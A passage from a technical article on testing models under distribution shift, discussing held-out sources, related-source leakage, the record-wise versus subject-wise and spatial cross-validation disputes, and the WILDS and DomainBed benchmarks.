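|---|---|---|
| Fixed OOD set: the same few sources always form the test set | 1 | The score depends on which sources the designer picked, and repeated use fits policies to them |
| Leave-one-source-out | One per source | Close relatives of the held-out source stay in training |
| Grouped k-fold: a random division of the sources into k groups, each held out in turn | k | The score changes with the random division |
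| Held-out category: all sources of one kind at once | One per category | There are few categories, and each takes a lot of training data with it |

The six operators in the example require one run with a fixed held-out set, six with leave-one-source-out, three with grouped 3-fold, and three if each country is treated as a category of operators.

A fixed held-out set suits a public benchmark because everyone can train once and compare scores on the same test. Luo and colleagues supply fixed sets of OOD traces for bitrate policies. Leave-one-source-out uses all the data for testing, but it requires a separate training run for each source. Fomin could train each logistic regression in minutes, but notes that the computation could be prohibitive for a method that fine-tunes a large model each time.

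Hinduja and colleagues measured how much grouped k-fold results depend on how the subjects are randomly divided. They used BP4D+, a common benchmark for facial action units, and divided its subjects into three groups in four ways, which gave twelve test groups. One network's F1 score for action unit 24 (pressed lips) ranged from 0.10 to 0.32 across these groups. Averaged over twelve action units, the 95% margin was ±0.065. Seventeen published methods scored between 0.627 and 0.668 on this dataset, and they conclude that much of the ranking of these methods is unreliable.

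That conclusion is somewhat too strong. The margin of 0.065 applies to one action unit in one test group, while published scores average over all twelve units and all the groups, so they should vary less. If the three groups were independent, averaging over them would by itself reduce the margin for a single unit to 0.065/√3 ≈ 0.038. Two methods tested on the same division are also partly affected by the same chance variation. Still, a gain of 0.01 from a single division is weak evidence, and repeating the division a few times would show how much the gain varies.

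Leave-one-source-out involves no random choice of which sources to hold out, because it holds out each one in turn. But its result still depends on which sources the dataset happens to include, and training runs can still differ by chance.

Holding out a whole category is usually the hardest test, although the extra difficulty varies. When Fomin held out whole categories instead of single datasets, overall accuracy fell by another 2.6 points. Accuracy fell by far the most on harmful requests, but they make up less than 1% of the prompts. The benign datasets, where accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.5%, contributed much more to the overall drop. Accuracy fell only from 70.8% to 69.8% on jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety rules) and from 62.3% to 61.6% on instructions hidden in emails, code or tool outputs. On one dataset of malicious emails, accuracy rose by 9.9 points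 when the related datasets were also held out.

### Checking for related sources

Two sources can have different names and still share examples, people or methods. If one is in training and the other in the test set, the test is easier than deployment on an unrelated source. In the invented dataset, the error for a new operator was 4.21 when training included another operator from the same country, and 6.30 when it included none. A shared research team or piece of software would have the same effect.

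The tester can first check for duplicates across sources. Comparing files or text easily finds exact copies. To find near-copies, the tester can convert each example into a vector of numbers and inspect the closest pairs. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets. All were benign prompts, such as common instructions and email headers, from datasets with only benign prompts. When one of these datasets is held out, copies of its prompts remain in the others, so the accuracy on held-out benign datasets may be a little too high.

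The tester should next check each source's provenance by recording who collected it, with what equipment and, for artificial data, with what generator. Two trace sets from one simulator with different settings may count as one source if the claim is about real networks. Fomin merged two password-extraction datasets, Gandalf and Mosscap, because they used the same system prompt (the standing instructions that a language model receives before the user's message). Fomin warns that when datasets share a methodology, holding out one of them understates how much performance drops in deployment.

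The results of Hinduja and colleagues may contain an example. Several of the same researchers created both BP4D and its successor, BP4D+. When either was held out, the other stayed in training, and the model's F1 score averaged over twelve action units was 0.61 on BP4D and 0.57 on BP4D+. It was only 0.33 on GFT, which a largely different team created. The gap may come from the relationship between the two BP4D datasets, or from most action units being rarer in GFT, since F1 scores tend to be lower for rare ones. Training without either BP4D dataset would help to separate the two explanations.

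A third check is to train a classifier that predicts the source of each example, as Fomin did. If it can't tell two trace sets apart, their inputs are probably similar, and the tester should consider holding them out together. High accuracy shows that the sources differ, but it doesn't prove that the held-out source is a hard test, because the difference may be irrelevant to the task, such as a difference in file format.

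After finding that sources are related, the tester can delete the duplicates, merge the sources or hold them out as a group. Related sources can stay split between the training and test data if the deployed policy will always have a related source in its training data, as when an operator expands within one country.

### When the policy will return to known sources

Holding out sources is too pessimistic if the policy will mostly meet sources it already knows. In the first example of the previous section, the squared error was 1.01 on the five known networks and 5.80 on a new one. Suppose 90% of future sessions use the known networks. A model that recognises them, and falls back on the grand mean for a new network, will have an error of

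0.9 × 1.01 + 0.1 × 5.80 = 1.49

The held-out score alone would overstate this error almost fourfold, and a random split would understate it by about a third. The tester needs both scores and an estimate of the share of new sources.

Even for known sources, a random split may be the wrong test, because it can put Tuesday's traces in the training set and Monday's in the test set. A deployed policy can't train on data from the future. Splitting by time, so that all test traces are later than the training traces, avoids this problem and keeps the known networks in training.

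Two disputes, one in medicine and one in ecology, turned largely on whether the model would meet new sources or return to familiar ones.

### Records or subjects

Saeb and colleagues compared two ways to split data from wearable sensors and phones. A record-wise split divides the records at random, and a subject-wise split holds out whole people. They used a public dataset of 10,299 records from 30 people walking, climbing stairs, sitting, standing or lying down with a phone. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to recognise the activity.

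The error was about 2% with record-wise splits, whether the data came from two people or thirty. With subject-wise splits it was 27% for two people and about 7% for thirty, with one person held out at a time. This matches the statistical model of the previous section, where the random-split error does not depend on the number of sources or the differences between them.

To find out which estimate was right, Saeb and colleagues also simulated patients and healthy people and tested each trained model on ten new simulated subjects. The subject-wise estimate was close to the true error, and the record-wise estimate was far too low. The gap between the two estimates narrowed as the number of subjects rose from 4 to 32, because individuals became harder to recognise.

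They then reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from such data and found that 28 of them used record-wise splits. The median reported error was 5.6% in the record-wise papers and 13.0% in the subject-wise ones. The papers cover different conditions, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

Max Little, a reviewer of the paper, objected in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), an exchange between two reviewers and the original team. In his model, each record is an independent draw from a mixture of people, so a random split gives training and test sets with the same distribution, but holding out a person does not. He supported this with speech data from people with Parkinson's disease. For one feature, each held-out person's distribution differed significantly from that of the rest,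 while successive records from the same person were almost uncorrelated.

This argument is sound if future records come from the same people. But a new patient also differs from everyone in training, so the mismatch that Little found is part of the diagnostic task. A record-wise split remains a problem even when a person's successive records are uncorrelated. In the model y_ij = μ + b_i + ε_ij, the records of person i vary independently around μ + b_i, but they share the offset b_i, which a record-wise split reveals.

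Little's other objections are stronger. If all the healthy subjects in a study are younger than the patients, a model can detect age instead of disease, and a subject-wise split will not expose the mistake. Estimates from a few very different people also vary widely. He adds that a model may do badly on a left-out person because the training data lack a pattern that only this person shows. That would be a real weakness for new patients, though a larger study might remove it. He suggests running both splits and looking for the cause of any large difference.

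In their reply, Saeb and colleagues point out that a record-wise split of a small study would let a model "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. They accept that subject-wise tests can be too optimistic, because the developers have usually seen the test subjects' data even if the algorithm was not trained on it. They propose using large datasets with a test set kept apart from the start, or running a replication study registered in advance.

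The other reviewer, Gaël Varoquaux, resolves the main disagreement with conditional expectations. For new patients, the expected error averages over the subject's identity, so all of a person's data must be on one side of the split. For the future of a known patient, the error is conditional on identity, so that person's earlier records belong in training. Varoquaux also advises against leaving out one example at a time and recommends test sets of 10% to 20% of the data, because a small test set measures the error poorly. Leave-one-source-out partly avoids this problem if each source has many examples, but each run still tests only one source.

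Not all later papers follow the subject-wise rule. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation predicts long term survival in Gottingen minipigs* calls it best practice to run both splits, because record-wise tests overestimate performance and subject-wise tests underestimate it. For new subjects, however, the subject-wise estimate would be closer to the truth and only slightly pessimistic on average. That study trained on 22 of its 24 animals at a time, and in the statistical model, going from 22 to 24 sources lowers the error by less than half a percent of the variance between sources. A systematic review, *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, found two studies that had still pooled all participants' days and split them at random.

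### Maps of forest biomass

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, used forest inventories of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. They combined the plots into about 60,000 one-kilometre squares and trained a random forest to predict each square's biomass from satellite images, climate and terrain. Biomass was correlated between squares up to about 120 km apart, so with a random split, most test squares had similar neighbours in the training set.

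| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10-fold cross-validation | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Spatial cross-validation, 44 clusters of squares held out in turn | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Always predicting the training mean | – | 82 |

(R² is the share of the variation in biomass that the predictions account for.)

Ploton and colleagues also removed all training squares within a chosen distance of each test square. The model's R² fell from 0.50 with no exclusion to about 0.15 at 50 km and almost zero beyond 100 km. A model given only each square's coordinates did about as well as the full model at every distance. They then predicted the coordinates from the satellite and environmental data, with a typical error of about 25 km. This test works like a source classifier and indicates that the full model could estimate where a square was and use the biomass of its neighbours.

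Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021) that a map's accuracy is its average error over all its squares, including those close to the training data. Measuring a probability sample, in which every square has a known, positive chance of selection, gives an unbiased estimate of that error. The estimate remains unbiased even if the sample includes squares next to the training data and neighbouring squares are correlated.

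They tested this on an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon, which they treated as the truth to calculate each model's real error. They drew 500 training samples of 500 squares under each of three sampling plans. The probability sample gave unbiased estimates every time. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training squares were spread over the area, but underestimated the error when they were clustered. Spatial cross-validation overestimated the error under all three plans.

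Much of this pessimism comes from the distances involved. The area measures 928 by 1,642 km, so 500 evenly spaced training squares are about 55 km apart, and no point on the map is much more than 40 km from one. The spatial tests followed the method of Ploton and colleagues, with an exclusion radius of 350 km, so for the evenly spaced samples they measured the error at distances from the training squares that did not occur on the map.

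The African inventories, by contrast, had dense clusters of plots and large areas that nobody had sampled. Wadoux and colleagues found that random cross-validation is too optimistic for such data. If half the mapped forest lay next to inventory plots and half lay more than 100 km away, the typical error over the whole map would be about √((56.5² + 82²)/2) ≈ 70 tonnes per hectare, between the random and the spatial estimates. The model that Ploton and colleagues tested has almost no skill far from the plots, but Wadoux and colleagues showed that error measured there is a poor estimate of a map's average error when most of its squares are close to plots.

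A streaming company could follow the advice on probability sampling by testing a policy on a random sample of its own sessions. This would give an unbiased score for its current audience, but no information about a country it has not yet entered, because it has no sessions there to sample.

Later work has focused on cases where no probability sample is available. Members of the Wadoux team returned to one such case in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022). Linnenbrink (2024) agrees that probability sampling is the ideal but notes that limited access and high costs often rule it out. The paper's alternative is kNNDM, a form of cross-validation that chooses the folds so that test points are about as far from the training data as the points on the map are. Some mapmakers still use spatial folds. *Managed rainforests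 support higher carbon density and sequestration in the Congo Basin*, for example, divides its data into ten geographical clusters for most forest types. According to Nowosad and Meyer (2026), researchers agree on the value of an independent probability sample but still disagree about how to evaluate a map without one.

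## WILDS: how much of a drop is due to the shift

A model may score lower on a held-out source than on its training sources partly because the held-out source is harder, in which case even a model trained on it would score low. Koh and colleagues had to separate the effect of difficulty from that of the shift when they built WILDS, published in its final form in 2021.

WILDS has ten datasets. Koh and colleagues worked with experts from each field to find realistic splits, and included several sources in every training set so that a model could learn what varies between them. Most datasets have ID validation and test examples from the training sources, as well as separate OOD validation and test sets.

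| Dataset | Task | Source | What changes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photo | Camera | New sources |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour tissue | Hospital | New sources |
| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment that cells received | Experimental batch | New sources |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict a molecule's laboratory test results | Group of similarly built molecules | New sources |
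| GlobalWheat | Find the heads of wheat in a photo | Photo session | New sources |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Demographic group mentioned | Proportions of known sources |
| FMoW | Name the land use in a satellite image | Year and region | Both: new years, known regions |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from a satellite image | Country, urban or rural | Both: new countries, known types of area |
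| Amazon | Predict a review's star rating | Reviewer | Both: new reviewers, scored on those served worst |
| Py150 | Complete Python code | Code repository | Both: new repositories, scored on class and method names |

### Splitting a drop into difficulty and shift

In an invented example, a classifier trained on broadband traces predicts whether the next chunk of a video will stall. It is right 90% of the time on new broadband traces and 70% of the time on mobile traces, a drop of 20 points. A second classifier, trained on the same number of mobile traces, is right 78% of the time on mobile traces. So 12 points of the drop occur because stalls are harder to predict on mobile networks, and the other 8 are due to training on broadband traces instead of mobile ones.

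Let A(s→t) be the accuracy of a model trained on source s and tested on source t, with b for broadband and m for mobile. Then

A(b→b) − A(b→m) = [A(b→b) − A(m→m)] + [A(m→m) − A(b→m)]

20 = 12 (difficulty) + 8 (shift)

A training method that makes the classifier robust to a change of network could recover about 8 points. Recovering the other 12 would probably take better inputs or a better model.

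Koh and colleagues ran the comparison on data about where proteins bind to DNA in different types of cell. For the protein MAX, a model's average precision (how well it ranks the true binding sites, out of 100) was 68.3 on the cell types it was trained on and 45.0 on liver cells. A model trained on liver cells reached 57.6. About 10.7 points of the 23.3-point drop were therefore due to the difficulty of liver cells and 12.6 to the shift. The liver model had less training data, so the shift may account for more than this.

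A shift can also be hidden when the new data is easier to predict. In another WILDS experiment, a model trained on Amazon reviews from four product categories predicted the star rating correctly 75.4% of the time on those categories and 75.2% of the time on clothing, shoes and jewellery. But a model trained on clothing reviews was right 83.0% of the time on that category, so the shift lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, and the easier category offset nearly all of that drop.

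### Five in-distribution baselines

To measure the effect of the shift alone, we have to keep the test distribution fixed while changing the training data, which usually takes more labelled data from the new source than anyone has. Koh and colleagues describe five ways to obtain an ID score, and these methods produce different results in the streaming example. Suppose a third classifier, trained on the same total number of traces but with half from each network, is right 88% of the time on broadband and 76% on mobile, or 82% on average.

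| ID baseline | Trained on | Tested on | ID score | Score compared with it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Mobile | Mobile | 78 | 70 | 8 |
| Mixed-to-test | Both | Mobile | 76 | 70 | 6 |
| Train-to-train | Broadband | Broadband | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Random split | Both | Both | 82 | 70 | 12 |
| Average | Both | Both | 82 | 76 (worst source) | 6 |

*Test-to-test* isolates the effect of the shift, but a fair comparison needs as much training data from the new source as the original training set contained, and none of the ten WILDS datasets has that much.

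*Mixed-to-test* also keeps the test distribution fixed and needs fewer labels from the new source. Because the model has to fit both sources, it may do worse on the new one than a specialised model would, which would make the estimated effect of the shift too small. If a model trained on both sources still can't do well on both, the problem lies in the model or its inputs, and training for robustness is unlikely to solve it.

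*Train-to-train* is the easiest baseline to run for a new source, because it reuses the model from the OOD test and needs only some examples from the training sources that were left out of training. But the drop it measures includes any extra difficulty of the new source. It works best when there are many sources and the held-out ones are chosen at random, since the training and held-out sources should then be about equally hard.

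A *random split* is just as simple, but its test set contains both sources, so the 12-point drop still partly reflects a difference in difficulty between them. Koh and colleagues use a random split only for the molecule dataset, to match earlier work on it.

The *average* baseline, used for subpopulation shift, compares the model's average score with its score on the worst source. It takes no extra work, but the worst source may simply be harder than the others. In the example, the mobile classifier is right only 78% of the time, so 4 of the 6 points come from difficulty and 2 from sharing the training set with broadband.

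### The drops in WILDS

Koh and colleagues trained standard models by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average loss and ignores source labels.

| Dataset | Measure | ID baseline | ID | OOD | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| RxRx1 | Accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
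| OGB-MolPCBA | Average precision | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Accuracy, averaged over sessions | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| FMoW | Worst-region accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Amazon | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
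| Py150 | Accuracy on class and method names | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

The drops are not comparable between rows because the baselines differ. On FMoW, for example, a train-to-train comparison gives 57.4 and 32.8, a drop of 24.6 points instead of 16.3. About a third of the larger drop seems to come from the later images being harder.

The 36.2-point drop on CivilComments is the difference between accuracy on all comments and accuracy on the worst of 16 groups. Each group contains either the toxic or the non-toxic comments that mention one of eight identities. Some groups may be harder regardless of the training data. But a different training method, described below, raised the worst-group accuracy to 70.0 with the same comments, so at least 14 points of the drop were avoidable.

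On Amazon, chance accounts for 6.5 of the 18.1 points. Each reviewer in the test set has only 75 reviews, so measured accuracy would be low for some of them even if the model were equally accurate for everyone. Koh and colleagues calculate that accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile would then be 65.4%. New reviewers account for little of the rest of the drop, since the 10th percentile was already 57.3% among reviewers from the training set.

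#### Camelyon17: hospitals

The Camelyon17 images are small patches of lymph-node tissue, and the model has to decide whether the centre of each patch contains tumour. They come from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The training set has 302,436 patches from three hospitals. A fourth hospital provides the OOD validation set, and a fifth provides the test set of 85,054 patches. Half the patches in each set show tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

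Accuracy was 93.2% on the training hospitals, 84.9% on the validation hospital and 70.3% on the test hospital, where it also varied widely between training runs. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital as the test hospital because its patches looked the most different, so the 22.9-point drop is probably larger than it would be at a typical new hospital.

The ID patches also come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so the test hospital differs in its slides and patients as well as its laboratory. These effects are hard to separate with so few slides. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of models for tissue images, reports that when each hospital's slides were divided into sets without splitting any slide, the share of tumour patches ranged from 0.1% to 83% between sets. Its ID tests therefore also use patches from slides that appear in training.

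To check how much of the drop was due to the shift, Koh and colleagues moved one randomly chosen slide, with about 6% of the test patches, from the test hospital into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The shift therefore caused at least about 12 points of the drop, and training on more slides from the test hospital might have raised accuracy further. The remaining gap to 93.2% could be due to harder patches, unfamiliar slides or too little training data from that hospital.

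Differences in how laboratories stain their slides are probably the main cause of the drop. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that closed the gap on a related version of the dataset by varying the colours of the training images. They keep such methods in a separate leaderboard track because a technique designed for stains reveals little about new sources in other fields.

#### iWildCam: cameras

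The iWildCam dataset has 203,029 photos from 323 motion-activated cameras in several countries. The model assigns each photo to one of 182 classes, including "empty", which covers about a third of them. Koh and colleagues randomly assigned 243 cameras to training, 32 to OOD validation and 48 to the OOD test. The ID test uses photos from the training cameras taken on other days. All photos from one burst stay in the same set, so near-copies can't be split between training and test and inflate the scores, as they did in the silver mine.

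The main score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare species counts as much as the empty photos.

| Test photos | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training cameras, other days | 47.0 | 75.7 |
| 32 validation cameras | 37.4 | 62.7 |
| 48 test cameras | 31.0 | 71.6 |

The drop is 16.0 points in macro F1 but only 4.1 in accuracy. Which group of held-out cameras appears harder also depends on the measure, partly because the validation cameras took fewer empty photos, which affects accuracy, and partly because macro F1 averages only over the species that appear in a given set. So random assignment has not made the groups of cameras equally difficult, although the argument for using a train-to-train comparison here is that it would. Koh and colleagues expect the drop in macro F1 to be large enough to persist in a test-to-test comparison, but they did not run one.

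A score for the worst camera would be even less stable, because the number of photos per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) therefore averages accuracy only over cameras with at least 50 test photos.

#### Py150: code repositories

Py150 contains 150,000 Python files from GitHub, and the model predicts the next token (a word or symbol) from the code before it. The original split did not separate the files by repository. Koh and colleagues split them again, taking 79,866 training files from 5,477 repositories and 39,974 OOD test files from 2,471 others. The ID test set has another 20,000 files from the training repositories.

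Accuracy on class and method names fell from 75.4% on known repositories to 67.9% on new ones. On all tokens it fell less, from 74.5% to 69.6%, because punctuation and keywords are the same in every repository. Developers mostly use code completion for names, so the larger drop is more relevant. Train-to-train is a reasonable baseline because the dataset has thousands of repositories and divides them randomly between the ID and OOD test sets.

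The model had already been trained on another collection of GitHub code that overlaps with Py150, so Koh and colleagues put every repository from that collection into the training set to keep them out of the tests. This may be impossible for a code model trained on most of public GitHub. A tester would then need repositories created after the model's training data were collected.

### What CORAL, IRM and Group DRO changed

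Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods that use the source labels:

- *CORAL* penalises differences between sources in the means and covariances of the features in the network's last layer.
- *Invariant risk minimisation (IRM)* penalises features for which the best linear classifier differs between sources.
- *Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO)* minimises the loss on the training source where it is highest.

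| Dataset (OOD score) | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Outside CivilComments, the only gain over ERM was CORAL's 1.8 points on iWildCam. DomainBed, another benchmark, had also found that such methods had little advantage over ERM. On CivilComments, where all the groups are present in training, Group DRO gained 14 points by giving more weight to a small group on which the model did poorly. CORAL and IRM gained there because the implementation also sampled small groups more often, not because of their penalties.

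The results on Py150 show why a small drop is a poor target. IRM reduced the drop between known and new repositories from 7.5 points to 3.0, but only because its scores fell by 8.1 points on known repositories and 3.6 on new ones. Koh and colleagues ask developers to report both scores.

These comparisons do not rule out better versions of the methods. Koh and colleagues mostly reused the settings they had chosen for ERM and searched only a few penalty weights. On Camelyon17, they selected the smallest weight they tried for both CORAL and IRM. They also suspect that IRM did badly on iWildCam because its penalty is hard to estimate from cameras with few photos.

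### Datasets that did not qualify

WILDS included only datasets that showed a large drop, so the average drop in the benchmark overstates the drop from a typical change of source. Koh and colleagues also describe several datasets they left out. Training on older Amazon reviews instead of newer ones lowered accuracy on newer reviews by at most 1.1 points. For Yelp reviews, the largest such difference was 3.1 points.

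One excluded dataset has large differences between groups that are not due to a shift. It records 506,283 stops by New York police between 2009 and 2012 on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Officers found a weapon in 3.5% of them. Koh and colleagues, who say they oppose the policy behind these stops, trained a logistic regression to predict whether the person stopped had a weapon. They set its threshold to catch 60% of the weapons in the test data and measured precision, the share of flagged people who were carrying a weapon.

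| Training data (equal size) | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops of all groups | 13.5% | 18.3% | 36.2% |
| Stops of Black pedestrians only | 13.1% | 17.4% | 36.0% |

This is a test-to-test comparison for Black pedestrians, and training on their stops alone did not help. Black and Hispanic people made up over 90% of the stops, so underrepresentation in the training data can't be the cause. Koh and colleagues suggest that biased policing made the records of some groups noisier. Precision also depends on how many of the people stopped are armed. Police stopped Black people on much weaker grounds, since those stopped were five times less likely than white people to have the weapon that officers suspected.

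The case for excluding BDD100K, a driving dataset, is weaker. A model that recognised which kinds of object were in a photo was right 87.9% of the time in New York, where it was trained, and 86.9% in California. This is a train-to-train comparison, so the Californian photos could be easier, which would hide the effect of the shift, as easier test data did with clothing reviews. Koh and colleagues suspect that harder tasks, such as marking where each object is, would show larger drops.

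### Results since 2025

The original Camelyon17 result still holds for the original kind of model. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) trained the same network from scratch with nearly the same recipe and chose the model using only the training hospitals. The model's accuracy was 96.6% on those hospitals and 78.7% and 67.3% on the two held-out ones. Koh and colleagues chose their model the same way and got 98.7% on the training hospitals and 65.8% on the test hospital.

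Progress with training methods has been slow. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* kept the labelled splits, added unlabelled data, and found that methods using the unlabelled data had limited success. Citing earlier comparisons, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) still write in *ODP-Bench* that no algorithm has shown a significant improvement over ERM. That claim is too broad for subpopulation shift, given the gain from Group DRO on CivilComments.

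Yu and colleagues instead tested whether a model's score on a new source can be predicted without labels, for example from the model's confidence. They compared ten such methods on 29 datasets, six of them from WILDS. The methods mostly worked when the shift was artificial, such as added blur, but generally failed on natural shifts, so a tester still needs labelled examples from a new hospital or camera.

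Much recent work starts from models trained on large outside collections of images, but these models can still score poorly on the WILDS datasets without further training. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, scored 51.1 on Camelyon17, about the level of guessing, and 4.6 on iWildCam. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) also finds that CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, scores low on iWildCam and FMoW but improves greatly after further training on each dataset. However, one method, which blends the original model with the retrained one, did well on known sources but improved less on new ones.

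Scores from pretrained models should not be ranked with the 2021 results. The main WILDS leaderboard was meant for methods that use the standard data and networks, so that a better score could be credited to the training method. When a model has been pretrained on outside data, its gain may come from images in that data that resemble the held-out source. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) uses the official Camelyon17 split with features from Phikon, a pretrained model for tissue images, so it says its results are not a standard leaderboard entry.

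Some new results also still combine the effects of difficulty and shift. *Chaos Is a LADDER* measures the drop on FMoW as accuracy on ID validation images minus accuracy on OOD test images. This is a train-to-train comparison, which in the original experiments gave a drop on this dataset about 50% larger than the mixed-to-test comparison did.

*PRISM* goes further towards separating the two by training on each of the five Camelyon17 hospitals and testing on each of the others, which gives 20 pairs. It tests the calibration of eight pretrained models, or how well their predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. Calibration depended mostly on the test hospital and less on the training hospital. If calibration is poor at a hospital no matter where the model was trained, that hospital may be intrinsically hard, or it may be unlike all the others. Scores from models trained and tested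 within that hospital could distinguish these cases, but the overlapping slides make those scores too high.

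## DomainBed: choosing a model without seeing the held-out source

A tester who holds out a whole source still has to choose settings, such as the learning rate, the number of training steps or the weight of a penalty. Settings chosen using validation data from the training sources may be the wrong ones for the held-out source. But if the tester uses the held-out source to choose them, the test no longer measures performance on an unseen source.

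Selecting the model that scores highest on the held-out source inflates its reported accuracy, partly through chance. Suppose a tester trains 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true accuracy of 70% on that source, and measures each with an independent standard error of 2 points. The highest of the 20 measurements will average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the tester would report about 73.7%. Measuring the selected version again on fresh examples from the same source would remove this bias.

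Even with fresh examples, the tester has still fitted the settings to this particular source. Someone who takes the classifier to another network has no labelled examples from there, so they can't choose settings the same way. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the benchmarking of domain generalisation "contradictory" because evaluating a model on a new source already uses that source. But researchers have to measure progress, so they try to choose settings with as little information from the test source as possible.

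### The testbed

Before 2020, some researchers in domain generalisation chose settings by poorly understood rules of thumb, and others did not report how they chose them. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. It introduced DomainBed, software for comparing methods under identical conditions on seven image datasets.

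| Dataset | Sources | What differs between sources |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 | How often a digit's colour agrees with its label |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 | Rotation of the digits, from 0° to 75° |
| PACS | 4 | Style: photo, art, cartoon, sketch |
| VLCS | 4 | Photo collection |
| Office-Home | 4 | Style: art, clip art, product photo, ordinary photo |
| Terra Incognita | 4 | Location of a wildlife camera |
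| DomainNet | 6 | Style, such as clip art, painting or quick drawing |

The first release compared ERM with eight specialised methods. Three of them, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, also appear in the WILDS experiments. MMD resembles CORAL but measures the difference between sources in another way. DANN and C-DANN train the features so that a second network can't predict which source an image came from. Mixup trains on blends of images from different sources, and MLDG simulates a change of source during training.

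Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each source in turn. For each method and test source, they drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters. They ran the study three times with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits, so their standard errors also reflect chance variation in the hyperparameter search. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

### Three selection rules

DomainBed splits each source at random into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%). It uses the large parts for training and the final score, and the small parts for choosing settings.

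*Validation on the training sources*

1. For each combination of settings, train a model on the large parts of all the training sources.
2. Measure its accuracy on their small parts, pooled together.
3. Keep the model with the highest accuracy.

*Leave-one-source-out within the training sources*

1. For each combination of settings and each training source, train a model on the other training sources and measure its accuracy on the one left out.
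2. Average these accuracies over the training sources.
3. Take the settings with the highest average and train a final model with them on all the training sources.

*Validation on the test source (the "oracle")*

1. For each combination of settings, train a model on the large parts of all the training sources for a fixed number of steps.
2. Measure its accuracy on the small part of the test source.
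3. Keep the model with the highest accuracy.

Validation on the training sources assumes that the test source resembles them, whereas leave-one-source-out validation assumes only that the training and test sources are drawn from the same population. In the earlier statistical model with five networks, validation on the training sources would select the source-recognising model, which is the wrong choice for a new network. Leaving out each network in turn gives squared errors of 9.01 for that model and 6.00 for the grand mean, so leave-one-source-out validation correctly selects the grand mean.

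Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include the oracle to see how much a better selection rule might gain, but they do not consider it a valid way to benchmark. To select a model with it, they evaluate each combination of settings only once on the test source. The final score comes from other images in the test source, so the oracle's advantage is not a chance fit to particular images.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured how much this advantage shrinks when the same settings must be used for several test sources. They used NICO++, a set of photos sorted by background. When they used the oracle to choose settings separately for each of three held-out backgrounds, average accuracy was 1.26 points higher than with validation on the training sources. When they used it to make one choice for all three, the advantage was 0.72 points.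 On the other three backgrounds, the advantage fell from 0.49 points to 0.10. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend testing each model on several held-out sources. They add that DomainBed's protocol doesn't fully prevent tuning on the test source, because researchers can use what they know about it to narrow the range of settings before the search begins.

### A four-source example

In an invented example, a tester has trace sets from broadband, 4G, Wi-Fi and 3G networks and holds out 3G. The tester trains a streaming policy with settings X, Y and Z and measures its average QoE per chunk.

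| Score used for selection or testing | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation traces from broadband, 4G and Wi-Fi | **1.60** | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| Broadband, after training on 4G and Wi-Fi | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| 4G, after training on broadband and Wi-Fi | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Wi-Fi, after training on broadband and 4G | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Average of the previous three rows | 1.00 | **1.20** | 1.10 |
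| Validation traces from 3G | 0.30 | 0.50 | **0.60** |
| Final score on the other 3G traces | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

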